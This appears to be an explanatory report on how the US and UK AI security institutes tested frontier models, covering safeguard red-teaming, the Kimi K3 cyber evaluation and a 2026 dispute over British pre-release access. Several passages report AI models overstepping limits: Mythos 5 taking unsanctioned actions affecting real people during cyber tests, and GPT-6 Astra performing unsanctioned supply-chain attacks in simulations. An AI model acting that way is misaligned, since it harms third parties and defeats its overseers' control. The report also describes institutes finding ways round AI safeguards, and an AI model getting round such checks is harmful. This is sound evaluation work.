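CAISI examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that CAISI had early access to the product and attacked the released version in July. It found two previously unknown security flaws that, in some circumstances, could have put a user's session and accounts at risk. At first CAISI thought the product's other protections made the flaws harmless, but it then found a way round those protections that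 worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of receiving the report.

UK AISI tested whether people could get past OpenAI's safeguards and obtain help with biological weapons. The testing began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the British team unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and its internal rules on biological misuse. The team could also read the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. The two sides met about once a week, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards between rounds of testing.

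UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led OpenAI to change the product's engineering. Others led it to change how it enforces its rules or to retrain the classifiers that detect harmful content. OpenAI did not say how long these fixes took. According to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the full system substantially stronger by the end, when finding a general way around it took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. Some of the earlier failures would have been much harder for a real attacker to find, because the testers had inside information and OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

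Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how both institutes tested its Constitutional Classifiers, which look for attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The institutes tried several versions before Anthropic released the classifiers with models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and kept testing afterwards. Anthropic gave them versions of its models with protection ranging from none to full, documents on how the safeguards worked, and the classifiers' scores as the tests ran. It patched one group of weaknesses, and after another finding it redesigned the structure of its safeguards rather than blocking a single attack. Anthropic did not report how long the repairs took or which institute found which weakness.

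NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) described all this research as "completed in partnership with" UK AISI. That description is generous for the OpenAI work, because the two teams worked on different subjects and OpenAI's account does not describe them working together. The Anthropic tests were closer to joint work because both teams attacked the same classifiers, but each did so under its own agreement with the company, and the institutes published no shared results. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* called the collaboration with CAISI successful but did not describe how the two had divided the work.

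Unlike the 2024 reports, the 2025 accounts record what the developers changed in response. But almost all the detail comes from the companies, which had an interest in presenting the work as a success. NIST's notice described the institutes' continuing aims in nearly the same words as the Tech Prosperity Deal, but left out the exchange of talent.

### The joint evaluation of Kimi K3

The institutes' next published joint evaluation was of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights, the trained parameters, by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. The assessment tested a publicly accessible model, as the governments had promised to do in April 2024.

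The timing mattered because an open-weight release is permanent. UK AISI had explained earlier that month in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer cannot withdraw such a model or monitor its use, and that users can remove its safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards were weak to begin with and did not stop it from attempting cyber attacks during the tests.

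The institutes used two main tests. The first, ExploitBench, is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Each of its 41 tasks is built around a known flaw in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn the flaw into an exploit, a working attack. It earns credit for progress, from reaching the faulty code up to the most severe outcome, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

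The second test, The Last Ones, is one of UK AISI's simulated networks. The model starts with access to a fictional company's network of about 20 machines and has to complete a 32-step attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The institutes gave Kimi K3 ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).

They compared it with GLM-5.2, the open-weight model with the strongest cyber skills as of June 2026, and with the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the American score on ExploitBench.

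| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Tasks with the most severe outcome | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. In earlier tests, the two most reliable American models had done so six and seven times out of ten. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access and directed it to do so. Ten attempts are too few to show how often it would succeed, since a true rate of 1% or 40% could plausibly produce one success. The average of 17 steps may also overstate progress. TechInformed pointed out that the later steps demand longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model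 that reaches step 17 has done less than half of the work.

### The capability scale

The institutes also placed the models on a single scale of cyber capability, using a statistical method that accounts for the difficulty of each task. On this scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, or a chance of about 91%. On a harder task, where the first model has a 10% chance, the second has about 53%.

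The Decoder described 400 points as a tenfold jump in probability, which cannot be right, because a 50% chance would become 500%. The error matters most on easy tasks, where a large lead in points adds little to the chance of success.

Kimi K3's place on the scale is less certain than the other models'. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only some of their tests, and its overall score comes from ExploitBench alone. The other models' scores draw on more tasks and more kinds of cyber skill. ExploitBench's 41 tasks all concern one piece of software, so a model that was particularly weak on browsers would look weaker overall than it was.

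### How far the comparison holds

The network test was easier than a real attack because it had no defenders, did not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and was designed with a route to the end. However, Kimi K3 might have gone further with a higher token limit, since UK AISI had reported earlier in 2026 that raising such limits changes how capable models appear.

The institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full capability. This is the right way to compare capability, but it overstates the difference for an ordinary attacker, who would face those safeguards in the public versions and little resistance from Kimi K3. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, also noted that the institutes did not name the American models included in the average.

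The joint assessment put the American lead first and included a chart of American and Chinese models over time. UK AISI's own earlier study had expressed the gap in months, finding that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The two findings are compatible, but an American reader of the joint assessment might conclude that the lead was comfortable, when the earlier study had shown British readers that defenders had less time to prepare.

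American officials also made claims that the tests could not settle. According to The Decoder, Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's model Fable, a practice called distillation, and of having access to Nvidia chips that fall under American export controls. The Decoder argued that the cyber results support the distillation accusation. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced questions about cyber attacks, so a model trained on Fable's answers would have seen few good examples and might be weak in that area. But a model could also get the same scores if its developer had put little effort into training it to write exploits. The assessment contains no evidence about how Moonshot trained the model.

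Moonshot published the weights on Monday 27 July, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. The licence lets others modify and distribute the model, though some businesses that sell access to it need a separate agreement. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.4 terabytes of memory even if compressed to half a byte each. That is too much for an ordinary computer, but a well-funded group could run the full model.

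UK AISI had said it intended to test Kimi K3 on the same basis as other open-weight models once the weights were public. As of 25 November 2026, its list of publications included no such test. The institutes updated their joint assessment on 12 August but still labelled it preliminary.

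## The 2026 dispute over British access to unreleased American models

In September 2026, two months after the joint evaluation of Kimi K3, UK AISI's access to new American models became uncertain. Anthropic released a model without giving it to the institute first. Politico then reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until the US government had examined them. The Telegraph reported in October that the Trump administration had reversed this decision. Both steps became public through the press rather than government announcements, and some details remain unclear.

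### Access by consent

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explained that UK AISI relies on developers' goodwill because it has no legal power to demand models, and that changing this would take legislation.

The American institute's access has also been voluntary, first under its August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and then under the duties Lutnick gave CAISI in a departmental statement.

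The US government can restrict what American developers export, but the British government has no comparable power over them.

### Washington's growing role

In May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft made a separate, parallel agreement with UK AISI. An executive order on the voluntary review of new models followed in June.

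The same month, the US government also temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect banned foreign users from both, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). The Commerce Department had raised concerns that users could get round the models' safeguards. Access later resumed, but *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that the episode left people afraid that the United States could cut off the most advanced models without warning.

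These models were sensitive because of their cyber attack capabilities. An earlier Mythos model had led finance ministers and central bankers to hold crisis meetings about the danger to the financial system. Such worries give a government reason to control who receives the next model and when, and allied testers are among the first outsiders to receive one.

### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched its next model on 1 September 2026 in two forms. Fable 5.1 was for general use, while Mythos 5.1 had looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and was available only to vetted users. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not submitted Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI before release, although American testing organisations had received it. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing.

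IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave no reason for the decision and did not connect it with UK AISI's earlier findings about Mythos 5. UK AISI had paused its riskiest cyber tests after disclosing on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) later examined the incident.

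In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and that the company was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. The US government therefore had some part in decisions about foreign access, but the announcement does not establish that officials told Anthropic to exclude UK AISI.

The British institute could still study Fable 5.1 after its release, as any customer could, but that is a poor substitute for early access to Mythos 5.1. Fable's safeguards block many requests about cyber attacks, so a tester learns more about the safeguards than about what the model can do without them. Testing after release also comes too late for the developer to fix a problem before the public has the model.

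Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for the two versions, reported the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model the company had released. It also raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The model did undergo some outside testing, with METR, an American evaluation group, examining its ability to speed up AI research.

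OpenAI acted differently that same week. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, whose cyber capability it classified as "critical". The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that UK AISI tested the model before its public release, with the filters that block cyber attacks switched off. British access therefore varied by company at the start of September, and any limits Washington had set by then had not stopped all British pre-release testing.

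The British government's first response was mild. The Cabinet Office told reporters that UK AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", without explaining why the institute had not received the model or saying whether ministers had asked for it.

### The White House request

Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle.

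A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, as Stan noted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). The White House did not reply to either outlet. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Unnamed officials on both sides described the same request, so its existence is reasonably well established, but its exact terms are not.

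Trump and Andy Burnham met at the United Nations in New York on 22 September, two days before Politico's report. The same day, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit to UK AISI. All three models were already public when Politico published its story, so the institute could no longer test them before release.

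The administration official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before American companies shared the models with partners. The official added that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

The security argument has some force. A model that is very good at finding software flaws may find them in systems the US government uses. Until those flaws are fixed, each additional organisation with access to the model adds some risk, even one that belongs to an ally. But UK AISI's testers are a small group, and they may find weaknesses that American reviewers miss, as their 2025 work on OpenAI's safeguards suggests.

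The claim about past policy is harder to assess. UK AISI's early test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, under the previous administration, suggests that the United States did not always insist on going first. The pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra fits the stated policy only if American reviewers had finished before the British test began, which is unclear.

Politico described the request as setting an order for testing rather than permanently excluding Britain. But developers often have little time between finishing a model and releasing it, and if the American review took up most of that time, the British institute would have only a few days, or none. The institute had already been short of time when it tested o1 in 2024.

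It is also uncertain whether the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Stan, relaying Politico, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request so far and cited that model. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that a White House order had prompted the restriction, but Politico reported a request rather than an order. The date the companies received the request is not public. If officials made it after 1 September, it cannot explain the original decision.

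The 2024 memorandum limited information sharing, so it gave Britain little ground for a formal complaint. The White House had also addressed its request to the companies, not to UK AISI, so it could cut off the British institute's access to models without changing the agreement between the two institutes.

UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's model. On 28 September, four days after Politico's report, the institute published its results for GPT-6 Astra.

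### The reported reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped the request. It credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan, the AI minister. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report The Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

Accounts of the reversal differ. Reuters reported that American developers could now give UK AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. According to Butcher, the administration had "reinstated" the institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Reuters wording fits the legal position better, because the White House could withdraw its objection but the companies still had to decide whether to share their models. It is unclear whether the administration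 attached conditions, such as a right to test each model first.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. That measures how long the public knew about the restriction rather than how long it lasted. The reported reversal came 40 days after the release of Mythos 5.1.

Reuters saw the change as a softer American stance on international AI safety work. Trump's new AI task force had given another sign of this on 9 October, when it said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Butcher still expected further conflict. Narayan was about to argue in a speech in London that leading developers could not be left to regulate themselves, while Trump had maintained that American companies should largely police themselves. The two governments had settled, at least for the time being, who could test the models,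 but they still disagreed about what rules developers should follow.

### Testing after the reversal

Anthropic and UK AISI were cooperating publicly again by 23 October, when Anthropic published its investigation of the August incident and an accompanying independent report appeared on UK AISI's website. But the work concerned a model already in use, so it does not show whether early access had resumed.

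Anthropic's next release provided better evidence. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Two days later, Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviewed the models' system card and discussed its section on testing by UK AISI. Anthropic uses system cards to report tests carried out before release, so UK AISI probably had access before the public did. It is not clear how long it had access or whether American reviewers went first.

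UK AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and published the results on 1 December in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network in which the designers had not planted any route to a successful attack, which made it a harder test than the network used for Kimi K3. Both Astra models solved it.

The institute ran these tests with OpenAI's cyber safeguards disabled. Ordinary customers cannot disable them, so OpenAI was evidently still giving British testers special access. The tests could have taken place before or after the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, so the results alone do not show that OpenAI had resumed sharing unreleased models.

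### The letter to the prime minister

UK AISI's directors wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and the government published their letter the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). Burnham read two passages from it to a committee of MPs (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). In the first, the directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. In the second, they warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they stressed that they were highly uncertain.

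Both passages strengthen the case for access to models, though neither concerns such access or relations with the United States. If companies increasingly use unreleased models to build the next ones, some of the risk arises inside the companies before any release, and a government that sees only finished products will learn of that risk late.

Burnham came closer to addressing the issue in his principles for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. One was that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing risks effectively, and he suggested they might work inside the companies. Such checks would give outsiders more regular access than UK AISI has now. But he presented the principles as the start of an international conversation, and they gave the institute no new powers.

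### How to reduce the dependence on goodwill

Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that UK AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted. They wanted it to become useful in other ways in addition to pre-release testing, which they credited with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. It could help British AI-testing firms establish themselves, with Inspect as their common software, and help set the standards those firms must meet for government work. It could also take up neglected research, such as how to trace and verify what AI agents do.

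These proposals would make the institute less vulnerable to losing access to any one model, but would not make up for the loss, because private testing firms also need access to the systems they examine. Inspect can run the same test on many models, but only if developers make them available.

A British law requiring developers to submit their models would deal with a company that refused, but it would be less effective against a decision by the US government. If the US government prohibited a developer from sharing a model that British law required it to submit, the company could comply with both by keeping the model off the British market, leaving Britain unable to test or use it. UK AISI would therefore still need American consent to see the most advanced American models early, even with a legal power of its own.
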